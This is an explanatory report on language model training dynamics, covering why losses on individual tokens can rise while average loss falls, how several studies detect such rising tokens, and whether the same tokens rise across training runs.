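# Tokens whose loss rises again during language model training

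## How one token's loss can rise while the model improves

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. Developers train the model on billions of tokens of ordinary text, adjusting its parameters step by step to give more probability to the token that actually came next. During training, the average prediction error, or loss, falls along a curve smooth enough that laboratories rely on it when they plan larger models. Losses on single tokens are much less orderly. Many drop abruptly, others hardly move, and some fall and then rise again while the average keeps falling. The literature usually calls this rise "forgetting", but it can happen without any damage to the model, as a little arithmetic shows.

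### From a single prediction to the average

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces next-word prediction with an unfinished sentence about Walden Pond, whose water is "so beautifully ...". The next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", and unlikely to be "refrigerator". To predict the next token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1.

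The per-token loss, or surprisal, is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p

Loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, one half gives 1 bit, one quarter gives 2, and a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens gives 15.6. A rise of one bit therefore means that the probability of the right token halved. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, which for a single token is 1 divided by the token's probability. Some researchers plot loss and others plot perplexity, but the two always rise and fall together.

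Averaging these losses over a large set of tokens gives the aggregate loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write it as

L(a) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(a)

where a is the amount of training so far and ℓᵢ is the loss on token i. Each of the N items is a token in context, meaning one particular token together with the text before it. "Blue" after the Walden Pond sentence is one item, and "blue" in a weather report is another with a curve of its own.

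To draw such a curve, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points in training. *Pythia* (2023), a public suite of models in a range of sizes, includes intermediate checkpoints, and all its models were trained on the same data in the same order. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) instead trained their own 124-million-parameter model five times. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 steps apart at the end. They held out a fifth of their corpus from training and took ten tokens from each of 100,000 held-out sequences, which gave them a million curves per run.

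Loss on a training passage may fall because the model memorised it, and rise later because the model forgot it. This can't happen with held-out text, which the model never trained on, so a rise in loss there has to come from a change in how the model predicts in general.

### The shapes of a token's curve

Put training steps on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical one. The commonest picture of learning is a steady fall, but for individual tokens the fall tends to look like a single step down. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and found high plateaus, quick drops and then lower plateaus. They described each token's curve with an S-shaped function:

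ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

Here σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, τ is the point in training where the drop is centred, λ sets how abrupt the drop is, Δ is its height, and ℓ_post is the loss after it. The average of these fitted steps closely reproduced the aggregate loss. The average is smooth because tokens drop at different times, many early and progressively fewer later, so only a small part of the total is changing at any moment.

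Wang and colleagues allowed Δ to be negative because some of their curves went up. But each fitted curve can only rise or only fall, so when a token's loss falls and later rises, the fit follows whichever change is larger. Their method is better for finding when tokens are learned than for finding which tokens' losses rise.

Some tokens' loss stays flat at a low level because the model already predicts them well. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the tokens whose loss showed no further trend were mainly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Other tokens stay flat at a high loss. Chang and colleagues identified 32 tokens that the model never learned and so could not forget. Their final loss was very high and had almost never risen during training,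 and for 78% of them it never moved more than 20% from its starting value.

A token whose loss falls and then rises for good is a rising token, the subject of the sections below. In other cases the loss rises and then falls a second time, which is called double descent. Xia and colleagues saw this in larger models, on the same tokens whose loss simply rose in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues chose 269 tokens that had both large rises and very low final loss, and 92% of them had a sudden jump in loss of more than 2.5 bits that the model later recovered from. A jump of 2.5 bits divides the probability of the correct token by almost six.

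Finally, a token's loss may simply fluctuate. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages and sorted about 320,000 validation tokens by whether their loss started and ended high or low. The loss ended higher for 12% of the tokens. Among the tokens whose loss started and ended high, or started and ended low, many had a loss that kept fluctuating. Xia and colleagues also found fluctuating curves and left them out of their categories.

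### Why a better distribution makes some tokens worse

The probabilities a language model assigns to the possible next tokens always sum to 1. If training raises the probability of some tokens in a given context, it must lower the probability of others, and whenever one of those others is the actual next token, its loss is higher than before. The same constraint affects trained models. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noticed that a correct answer such as "computer" can score low only because a synonym such as "PC" takes some of the probability.

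Early in training, the model can give plausible tokens more probability by taking it from tokens that practically never occur in the context, which adds very little loss. Later, most of the probability is already on plausible tokens, so nearly any further improvement has to take some from a token that sometimes occurs, which raises the loss when it does.

Suppose a context has only two possible continuations, with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The model first gives each of them 0.5, then learns the true probabilities, and then overshoots.

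| Model's probabilities | Loss on the commoner token | Loss on the rarer token | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.51 bits | 1.74 bits | 0.88 bits |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 1.10 bits |

The model improves from the first row to the second, since its probabilities are now exactly right. Yet the loss rises by 0.74 bits on each rare token, which makes up 30% of the tokens in this context, and falls by only 0.49 bits on each common one. The average loss still falls because the common token occurs more often. Over 1,000 occurrences of the context, the total loss falls by about 340 bits on the 700 common tokens and rises by about 221 bits on the 300 rare ones.

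No list of probabilities can have an expected loss below 0.88 bits in this example. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on error detection, gives the general rule that expected loss equals a constant, fixed by the text itself, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. In the example, the constant is 0.88 bits and the initial divergence is 0.12. Some loss is unavoidable wherever the text could have continued in more than one way, so zero loss is the wrong target for most tokens, as Chang and colleagues note about their own measure.

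In the third row, the model has become overconfident, and its average loss is now worse than when it was guessing evenly. The average stays better than at the start until the model gives the more common token a probability of about 0.86. You can't tell from the rarer token's loss curve alone whether the model is improving or overconfident, because that loss rises as the model approaches the correct probabilities and keeps rising when it overshoots them.

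### Better calibration, lost ability, or noise

A rise in one token's loss therefore has at least three possible explanations, and the rest of this report examines which one applies to which tokens.

A token's loss may rise because the model is becoming better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, as when it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. In that case, the token whose loss rises is the 0.3 continuation, which the model had given too much probability until training corrected it. Chang and colleagues warn in a footnote that what they call forgetting can occur while the model matches text better overall.

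There is a theoretical reason to expect such corrections. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model gives these outputs more total probability than they have in real text, the loss falls when their probabilities are shrunk by a common factor and all probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If it gives them less, boosting them in the same way lowers the loss. The two totals should therefore match once training reaches a minimum of the loss, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The paper adds that models are often calibrated right after this kind of training, and shows GPT-4's results on multiple-choice questions as an example.

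The argument covers only a single threshold, and a model that gave every output the same probability would also pass the test. It also describes where training ends up, so a particular rise in a token's loss halfway through could still be a change for the worse.

Many early predictions are crude because they use little of the context, so the calibration reading could apply to them. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram prediction uses only how often a token follows the previous n − 1 tokens. So a unigram prediction uses only the token's overall frequency, and a bigram prediction depends only on the previous token. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that models track n-grams of increasing n during training, so a token can lose probability because the model has begun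 to use more of the context.

The second possibility is that the model really does lose an ability, taking probability away from a continuation that the context supports. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports something close to this. Its test sentences mention two people, say Mary and John, and then have John give a drink to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". On the choice between the two names, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model starts near 50% correct, drops to 32% at step 2,000, and ends close to 100%. Meanwhile, its average loss on a fixed sample of text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine further runs, with a different random seed, data order or starting parameters, all dipped below chance as well. The paper traces part of the dip to components that copy the repeated name into the prediction before the model has learned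 to suppress it.

This is good evidence that a falling average can hide a model getting worse at something, but weaker evidence about per-token loss. Dahiya and Blondin compared the two names with each other, and at the low point the correct name still had a probability of 0.0118, a loss of about 6.4 bits, which is far better than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The loss on "Mary" may well have been falling the whole time, but more slowly than the loss on "John". The model also began at chance, so it had no skill at this task to lose; it learned to favor the wrong name and later unlearned that preference. The 269 tokens of Chang and colleagues are perhaps a better case. The final loss on these tokens was very low, which suggests that the context pointed to them strongly all along, so a jump of 2.5 bits in the middle of training is hard to describe as a correction.

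The remaining possible explanation is noise. Each training step uses a small batch of text that also slightly changes the model's predictions on other text, so a token's loss at one checkpoint depends partly on what the model has just read. Loss can also rise across a whole run, as in one of the five models of Chang and colleagues, which had a small temporary increase at around step 500,000. They therefore measure variability, the spread of a token's loss over the last quarter of training, separately from forgettability, which adds up the rises along a smoothed version of the whole curve so that brief spikes count for little. Lin and colleagues examined the text of their fluctuating tokens and judged many of them to be noisy in another sense, as material that nobody could predict well.

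Noise is the easiest of the three to test for, because a rise caused by noise should not recur at the same place in a run with a different seed and data order. Telling better calibration from lost ability is harder, because the true probabilities, given in the worked example, are unknown for real text. A long context usually occurs once, with one continuation, and nobody knows whether that continuation was the 0.7 or the 0.3. Researchers have to estimate the probabilities from n-gram counts in the training corpus, or use constructed sentences, like the one about Mary and John, where the right answer is clear.

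## How rising tokens are detected and how many there are

To explain why a token's loss rises, researchers first need a rule that distinguishes a lasting rise from a temporary fluctuation. Three groups have published such rules, and a token that counts as rising under one may not count under another. Lin and colleagues found that 12% of tokens were rising, which they measured while training an already trained model further on a new kind of text.

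### A slope and a significance test

Xia and colleagues used the OPT models to score the first 2,048 tokens of 50 held-out passages from Project Gutenberg books. The first token of each passage has no preceding context, which left 102,350 tokens. Each token had one perplexity per usable checkpoint, with 18 to 36 checkpoints depending on model size. Wikipedia articles and subtitles gave similar patterns.

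They pick a starting checkpoint j, for example the one a tenth of the way through training. Then they divide the token's perplexity at each checkpoint i from there on by its perplexity at j, and fit a straight line:

PPLᵢ / PPLⱼ = α + β · (i − j)

The trend is upward if the slope β is positive and its p-value is below 0.05, and downward if β is negative and its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least that far from zero if the token's perplexity were flat apart from noise. A token with neither trend is "stagnated" if its first and last perplexities are both within 5% of the geometric mean of the whole series. Otherwise, it gets no label.

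Dividing by the perplexity at j can't change a label, because it scales the slope and its uncertainty equally. The label doesn't depend on the slope's size alone, so a tiny rise counts as upward if it is steady, while a large one may not if it is erratic.

A 5% change in perplexity is only 0.07 bits, so a flat token with modest noise can easily fall outside the stagnation rule's band. The rule also ignores the level of the loss, so a token stuck at a very high loss can count as stagnated. Xia and colleagues call stagnated tokens "already learned", but Lin and colleagues disagree because some of the flat tokens in their data were hard ones that the model never learned to predict well.

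Only around 60% of tokens got a label. The other 40% matter for counting rising tokens, because a straight line is a very poor fit for a loss curve that falls and then rises. When Xia and colleagues averaged the losses of the unlabelled tokens from the 10% mark onward, the curves of the three smallest models showed a slight fall, rise and second fall.

Xia and colleagues chart the shares of upward, downward and stagnated tokens for each model size and starting point, but give no table of the values. As the starting point moves later, the upward and downward shares shrink and the stagnated share grows. The researchers take this to mean that the models learn and forget fewer tokens as training goes on.

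Part of that shift would happen anyway, because a later start leaves fewer checkpoints. The 1.3-billion-parameter model has about 15 checkpoints from the 10% mark onward and 8 from the 40% mark. With 15 points, a straight line passes the test if it accounts for about 26% of the variation, but with 8 points it has to account for 50%. The same noisy rise can therefore be labelled upward from an early start and get no label from a later one. The 175-billion-parameter model has about 29 checkpoints after the 10% mark, so 13% is enough. The share of tokens labelled upward therefore varies with model size partly because the models have different numbers of saved checkpoints.

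The line is also fitted against checkpoint numbers instead of training steps. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, steps 30,000 to 40,000 fill three of the 14 intervals after the 10% mark, though they make up only 4% of the steps. Xia and colleagues say that the uneven spacing should not affect the analysis. Uneven spacing can't reverse the slope for a curve that only rises or only falls, but when a curve does both, it gives extra weight to the early part, which is usually the fall.

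### Four classes from the climb of a line

To find out which tokens are worth training on, Lin and colleagues took the finished TinyLlama model and trained it on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, saving a checkpoint after every billion. They fitted a straight line to each validation token's loss across the checkpoints and calculated how much the line rose from the first checkpoint to the last. If the rise was small, they compared the token's loss at the last checkpoint with the average loss at that checkpoint.

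| Class | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High to low | Line falls by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Low to high | Line climbs by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Low to low | Change of 0.2 or less, last loss at or below the average | 51% |
| High to high | Change of 0.2 or less, last loss above the average | 11% |

Training software normally uses the natural logarithm, so it measures loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If Lin and colleagues did the same, their threshold is a rise of 0.29 bits, which means the probability of the correct token fell by 18%.

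Despite its name, the low-to-high rule doesn't require the loss to start low or end high. It includes tokens whose loss goes from 6 nats to 7 as well as tokens whose loss goes from 0.1 to 0.4. The 12% is therefore the share of tokens whose loss line rose noticeably, from any starting level.

The two flat classes are split by whether a token's loss is above or below the average. Many tokens have losses near zero, and a few have very high losses that pull the average up, so most tokens fall below it however much the model has learned. The 51% in the low-loss flat class therefore doesn't show that the model had mastered half the text, though Lin and colleagues describe these tokens as already learned.

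Unlike the rule of Xia and colleagues, this one puts every token in a class, based on how much its loss changed rather than on a significance test of whether it changed. Lin and colleagues also plotted the curves of the four classes for Mistral-7B, a larger model that they trained further on the same web pages.

### One curve, several labels

Whether a token's loss counts as rising can depend on where the series begins. Suppose a model has ten checkpoints, and a token's loss falls from 5 bits to 2 and then climbs back to 3. The loss falls by 2 bits overall, but it rises by 1 bit if the series begins at the lowest point.

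| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (bits) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Perplexity | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8 |

This is a rising token by any ordinary reading. Its probability was 0.25 at the lowest point and ends at 0.125. The two rules give these results from three starting points:

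| Series starts at | Slope of the perplexity ratio | p-value | Label, Xia and colleagues | Climb of the loss line | Label, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | −0.055 | 0.06 | None | −1.54 bits | High to low |
| Checkpoint 3 | +0.027 | 0.43 | None | +0.43 bits | Low to high |
| Checkpoint 5 | +0.187 | 0.003 | Upward | +0.94 bits | Low to high |

When applied from the first checkpoint onward, neither rule detects a rise. The slope test gives the token no label, because the slope just misses significance and the first perplexity is far above the series mean. The climb rule classifies the token as learned, because the early fall in loss is larger than the later rise. The fitted line ends at 2.1 bits, but the actual loss there is 3.0.

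Both rules classify the token as rising if measurement starts at the fifth checkpoint. If it starts at the third, the token's loss is 3.0 bits at both the beginning and the end, yet the climb rule still labels it low to high. This happens because most of the later readings come while the loss is climbing, so the line slopes upward.

Both groups have practical reasons to start late. Near the beginning of training, almost every token's loss is about to drop steeply, so a line fitted from there would slope downward for nearly every token. But the starting point also affects which rises are counted. Starting at the 10% mark misses rises that ended before then, and it can also miss later rises that follow a long fall.

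### Fitting a step that may go up

Wang and colleagues fit their S-shaped step to every token's loss, and a token whose loss rises gets a negative drop Δ. In principle, one could count the rising tokens by counting the negative values, but the paper doesn't report that count. It sorts example tokens into learned, early-learning, late-learning and unlearned, with no class for tokens whose loss rises. The 50 example curves in its appendix, which the team chose for their strong signal, all show falling loss.

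In the appendix, the median drop in loss over all tokens is 0.815, and it stays between 0.79 and 0.86 in each of seven kinds of text, from general web pages to code. The share of rising tokens must therefore be below one half, because the median would be negative if more than half of the fits went up. This small median also suggests that the fits leave out the first steep part of training. A model that starts by guessing evenly over tens of thousands of tokens has a loss above 10 nats, so if the fits included that part, the typical token would show a drop of many nats.

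How closely the fitted steps add up to the aggregate loss doesn't determine the number of rising tokens either, because very different numbers are compatible with a close match. Each fitted step adds a pulse to the rate at which the average loss falls, centred where the token changes and with total area Δ. A rising token's pulse has the opposite sign. Sixty tokens that each fall by 1 bit and ten that each rise by 1 bit therefore change the total as much as fifty that each fall by 1 bit.

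Counting negative drops would also miss many rising tokens. A single step fitted to the invented token above from the first checkpoint would follow the 3-bit fall and settle at a lower plateau of about 2.4 bits, the average of the last seven readings, so its Δ would be positive.

Researchers also disagree about whether a step is the right shape. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, which trained the openly released model OLMo-2 on several different amounts of data, found that single-token loss curves varied widely, were often noisy, and had no obvious common shape. Power laws fitted a substantial fraction of tokens well. The best-fitting ones typically sloped downward, falling quickly and then ever more slowly. Some may have sloped upward, but the abstract doesn't give their share.

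The conflict with Wang and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. They acknowledge that real token curves are noisy and need not move in one direction. Their strongest evidence for a common shape comes from averaging curves within 40 groups of tokens, sorted by learning time. Averaging removes the noise that makes single curves look shapeless, but counting rising tokens requires labelling single curves.

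Wang and colleagues released the losses of one million tokens across training, along with their fitting code. Anyone can run all three rules on the same curves and see how much the results differ, which would be a better guide than comparing published percentages.

### Rises that come from noise and selection

Each of these rules will label some tokens as rising even though their loss has not changed in any lasting way. For the slope test, the false positive rate is known in advance. A flat series with independent noise has a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of cases, and the slope is positive in half of those, so the test labels 2.5% of such tokens as rising. If all of Xia and colleagues' 102,350 tokens were flat with independent noise, the test would still label about 2,560 as rising. A rising share of 2 or 3% would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise, but a share of 10% would need another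 explanation.

That other explanation could still be noise, because the 2.5% assumes that the noise at one checkpoint is unrelated to the noise at the next. Neighbouring checkpoints are slightly different versions of the same model, so a chance error at one probably persists for a while. If the noise at neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the standard deviation of the slope in a long series would be about 1.7 times what the test assumes, and the share of flat tokens labelled upward would rise from 2.5% to roughly 13%. The false-positive rate depends on this correlation, which Xia and colleagues don't correct for.

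Under the rule of Lin and colleagues, the share of flat tokens wrongly counted as rising depends on how noisy the loss is. Over 16 checkpoints with independent noise, the standard deviation of the fitted line's climb is about 0.8 times that of a single loss reading. If a flat token's loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, fewer than one in a hundred such tokens will cross the threshold for rising. At 0.25 nats, about one in six will. The strongly fluctuating tokens that Lin and colleagues found were mostly in messy text such as timetables, bibliographic references and strings of custom symbols.

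The shares of the four classes limit how much of the falling class noise can explain. Noise produces false falls as often as false rises, and the rising class holds only about 12% of tokens. Noise can therefore account for no more than about 12 of the 26 percentage points in the falling class, so at least 14% of tokens really did improve. The shares set no such minimum for the rising class, and noise could in principle account for all of it, though that seems unlikely given how much the training text had changed.

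The plots can also mislead. Xia and colleagues plot the average perplexity of upward tokens, using the same model to choose the tokens and to measure them, and every curve falls and then rises. The rise adds no new evidence, because they chose the tokens for rising over exactly that stretch. This selection also causes part of the fall. If every token's loss were flat apart from noise, the tokens that passed the test would be those that happened to read low near the starting checkpoint and high near the end. Selection wouldn't affect readings before the starting checkpoint, so the average there would sit at its normal level. The plot would then show a dip at the starting checkpoint and a climb after it, from noise alone. With 15 checkpoints, the average selected token would begin roughly one standard deviation below its normal level and end about as far above it.

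The loss on real tokens does fall steeply early in training, so much of the fall in these plots is genuine. The rest can be checked by choosing tokens with one set of loss measurements and plotting their curve with another. Using odd checkpoints for one set and even checkpoints for the other would help somewhat, but using two separate training runs would be better. Xia and colleagues do something close to this when they choose tokens on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and plot the same tokens for larger models. The loss also rises and then falls again in the larger models, which chance variation in the small model's measurements couldn't cause.

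Regression to the mean is a related danger for any class that depends on the first or last reading. If a token's loss fluctuates around 2 nats with no trend and happens to be 1.6 at the first checkpoint, its later readings will mostly be higher. A group of tokens chosen for low first readings will therefore show a rising loss, and a group chosen for high first readings will seem to improve. Lin and colleagues reduce this effect by fitting a line through all the checkpoints, but they don't remove it. With 16 checkpoints, a fluctuation in the first or last reading still changes the fitted climb by a third of the fluctuation's size, so a last reading that is 0.6 nats too high is enough to move a flat token into the low-to-high class. The choice between low-to-low and high-to-high depends on the last reading alone, so a strongly fluctuating token can land in either.

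### Why nobody can pool the published shares

The studies differ in too many ways to average their results into a single percentage of tokens whose loss rises during training.

| | Xia and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OPT, 125 million to 175 billion parameters | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Training observed | From a chosen point in a full run | 15 billion tokens added to a finished model | Full run of 300 billion tokens |
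| Text scored | Project Gutenberg books | About 320,000 validation tokens | Mixed Chinese and English text, mathematics and code |
| A token rises if | The perplexity slope is positive with p below 0.05 | The loss line climbs by more than 0.2 | The fitted drop is negative |
| Tokens left unlabelled | About 40% | None | None |
| Rising share | Charted; smaller for later starts | 12% | Not given, but below half |

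The differences in what each group observed matter most. Lin and colleagues began measuring TinyLlama after its steep early drop in loss, so that drop could not hide any rises. The model was also adapting to mathematical text, which can itself raise the loss on some tokens. Both facts probably make the 12% higher than the same rule would find in an ordinary run from scratch. Measuring from the first checkpoint of such a run lowers the share, because the early drop can hide later rises, as the invented token shows.

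The denominators also differ. Xia and colleagues count upward tokens as a share of all tokens, including the 40% that got no label, some of which would count as rising under a more flexible rule. Lin and colleagues assign every token to a class, so their rising class includes erratic tokens that the slope test would leave out. Model families also split text into tokens differently, so a rare word that is one token for one model may be three for another.

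The 12% includes some noise and leaves out tokens whose rise was smaller than an earlier fall, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how common rising tokens are. Chang, Tu and Bergen avoid the cutoff with their forgettability score, but it scores individual tokens and doesn't give the share that rise. Comparing runs with different seeds needs no threshold, so it is a better test of whether the rises are real.

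## Which tokens rise, and whether the same ones rise in every run

Chang and colleagues made that comparison with five models, in a study first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. The models had the same architecture, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule, and trained on the same 5.1 billion tokens of English web text. Each started from different random parameters and read the text in a different shuffled order. A training step covered 256 sequences of 128 tokens, so one pass through the corpus took about 156,000 steps, and a full run of a million steps made a little over six passes.

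### Scoring how much a token's loss rises

To compute forgettability, Chang and colleagues fit a curve made of 25 straight pieces to the token's loss, with the logarithm of the training step on the horizontal axis. They then add up every stretch where the fitted curve climbs:

forgettability = Σ max(0, fₖ₊₁ − fₖ)

Here fₖ is the height of the fitted curve at the k-th joint between pieces. Suppose the curve starts at 15.6 bits, the loss of a uniform guess, then turns at 4, 7 and 3 bits before ending at 5. The climb from 4 to 7 adds 3 bits and the climb from 3 to 5 adds 2, so the token's forgettability is 5 bits. Drops in loss add nothing, so a steep early one can't hide a later rise, as it did under the two trend rules.

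A token with a high score isn't necessarily a rising token. A loss that climbs from 3 bits to 8 scores 5 whether it stays there or comes all the way back. The score also doesn't depend on when the loss climbed. Because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, later pieces of the fit cover more steps. If the pieces divide the range from step 100 to step 1,000,000 evenly on that axis, the last one runs from about step 690,000 to the end, and the fit will flatten a rise that comes and goes within it.

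### Agreement among the five runs

Tokens' forgettability scores correlate at 0.79 on average between pairs of runs, so if a token's loss climbs a lot in one run, it usually climbs a lot in the others.

Chang and colleagues also compared whole curves, using the Euclidean distance between the fitted curves. For the median token, its curve in another run was closer than the curves of 99.93% of other tokens, which leaves about 700 in a million that were closer. This is weaker evidence about rises, because two curves are close if they drop at about the same time and settle at about the same level. Both properties repeat very well between runs, with correlations of 0.98 for final loss and 0.84 for the step at which a token is about half learned. A token's curves could therefore match closely across runs even if its smaller rises were random.

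Final loss can explain only part of the 0.79 correlation between runs. Forgettability correlates with final loss at 0.62, so the scores would agree somewhat between runs even if the rest of each score were random, but their correlation would be only about 0.38 (0.62 × 0.98 × 0.62). The rises themselves must therefore repeat to a fair degree.

It is harder to tell whether the rises happen at the same point in every run, because the forgettability score doesn't record when they happen. Chang and colleagues plot two high-scoring tokens with the curves from all five runs overlaid, and the peaks and dips line up. One is "lane", in a passage about fastlane, a tool for app developers, where the text has just reached "fast" for the second time. Two plots can't show how common such alignment is, and the whole-curve distances combine differences in timing with differences in loss level.

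A token's forgettability also has a correlation of 0.51 with how much its curve differs from run to run, so the tokens that rise most tend to have less reproducible curves. This is consistent with the 0.79, because the same tokens tend to be unstable in every run even though the course of the instability varies.

### What the shuffled data rules out

Chang and colleagues conclude from this agreement that a sudden change in a token's loss must come from some systematic difference between the models and optimizers just before the change and those at the beginning of training. The text at every step is a random sample from one corpus, so a change in the kind of text can't be the cause. The five runs also started from different parameters and trained on different batches at any given step, so neither the starting point nor the most recent batches can explain a rise that recurs in all of them.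 The models must all reach a certain state before the change, and from this the researchers infer that some kinds of learning depend on earlier learning.

For rises that recur, the argument works well against batches and seeds as the cause. Chang and colleagues claim recurrence only for "some instances", which they don't count.

The five runs cannot rule out causes that they all shared. The learning rate, for example, rose for the first 10,000 steps of every run and then fell linearly to the end, so a token whose loss always turns upward near step 10,000 might be responding to the schedule. A sixth run with a different warm-up would show whether the rise moves. The runs also shared a corpus. Shuffling changes when a model trains on a misleading passage, but each model trains on it about six times before the end, so a quirk of the corpus would produce similar rises in every run.

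The inference from "the models must reach a certain state" to "one ability depends on another" is also doubtful. Two tendencies could develop side by side, a fast one that lowers a token's probability and a slow one that raises it. The token's loss would then rise and fall on roughly the same schedule in every run, though neither tendency depended on the other. Chang and colleagues' data can't distinguish this difference in speed from dependence, and they cite earlier work in which most syntactic abilities improved in parallel from the start of training.

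### Other models and larger runs

A consistent rise in five small models might not recur elsewhere. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how similar runs of other models were, but they didn't compute forgettability, so their results test the claim only indirectly.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size, by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two runs' full next-token distributions on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. Runs converged quickly between steps 16 and 256, as they learned overall word frequencies. They diverged just as quickly until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and then slowly converged again. The average loss fell the whole time. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest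 hardly did at all. At the end of training, two runs of the smallest models were about as far apart as two untrained models, which are fairly close because both give almost equal probability to every token.

Chang and colleagues found the same sequence in a milder form. The losses of any two of their runs correlated above 0.95 from step 1,000 on, with a dip after the word-frequency stage and a recovery later. Fehlauer and colleagues object to correlations as a measure of agreement, because two models that predict from word frequencies alone would correlate almost perfectly even if one were much more confident. If one run has losses of 1, 2 and 4 bits on three tokens and another has 1.5, 3 and 6, the correlation is exactly 1, yet the third token has a probability of 1/16 in one run and 1/64 in the other. The objection doesn't apply to the whole-curve distances, but it does apply to the 0.79,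 which would not change if all the rises were twice as large in one run as in another.

Runs with different seeds differed mainly on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the runs differed more at the end of training than at the start. The regressions below show that rare tokens also have higher forgettability, so the claim that the same tokens rise in every run is least secure for the tokens most prone to rising.

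Some of this disagreement may come from a few bad runs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the final checkpoints of nine 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed in starting parameters and data order. The models with seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the rest, and both had spikes in their loss during training. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so four of their ten pairs at this size include seed 3. This probably makes their largest model look less consistent across runs than it normally is.

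Michaelov and colleagues also varied the architecture. They trained six seeds each of a transformer, the usual design for language models, and of two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. Within each seed, all three were trained on the same text at the same steps. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of the same words correlated at 0.93 or more across both seeds and architectures, so the broad course of learning is unlikely to be specific to one architecture. But these runs lasted only 4,000 steps, and the test words were all single tokens in sentences without names, which excludes much of the text whose loss rises most. The study includes models up to 12 billion parameters, but it compares seeds only in models up to 410 million.

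The largest matched runs are those of Wang and colleagues, who trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. The loss on the example tokens they plot drops at almost the same point in all three runs. These examples were selected, and they show when tokens are learned rather than when their loss rises. In a separate experiment on made-up arithmetic problems, Wang and colleagues changed the mixture of easy and hard problems between two runs. The order in which the two models learned 5,955 held-out problems correlated at 0.87, with more scatter among the ones learned late. This is a stronger test than changing the seed because the composition of the training data also differed, but each problem had exactly one right answer, which is rarely true of text.

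The order of learning repeats across runs in models well beyond 124 million parameters. But there is good evidence that the same tokens' losses rise in every run only from the five runs of Chang and colleagues. Checking this on the public Pythia seeds would take little compute.

### What predicts a rise

To find which properties of the text go with high forgettability, Chang and colleagues averaged each token's score over the five runs and fitted a linear regression to all one million tokens, adding one feature at a time. The most important feature is the token's 5-gram probability, or how often it follows the previous four tokens in the training corpus. Where the corpus lacks the five-token sequence, they use a shorter one. They first subtract the part of this probability that the token's overall frequency already predicts. The table shows how many percentage points each feature adds to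 the variance explained, both for forgettability and, for comparison, for age of acquisition, the step at which a token is about half learned.

| Feature, in order of entry | Added for forgettability | Higher values go with | Added for age of acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token's frequency | 8.3 | Lower forgettability | 76.3 |
| Token's 5-gram probability | 14.9 | Lower forgettability | 0.1 |
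| Length of the context | 0.2 | Higher forgettability | 0.1 |
| Frequency of the words in the context | 1.0 | Lower forgettability | 0.1 |
| Variety of contexts the token occurs in | 0.1 | Higher forgettability | 0.0 |
| Part of speech and position in the word | 2.8 | Depends on the category | 1.4 |
| All six | 27.2 | | 78.1 |

Word frequency alone predicts fairly well when a model learns a token, but it explains only 8.3% of the variance in whether the loss rises afterwards (a correlation of about 0.29). A token's probability given its immediate neighbours is a better predictor. Tokens that are unusual after the preceding four are the most likely to lose probability again during training.

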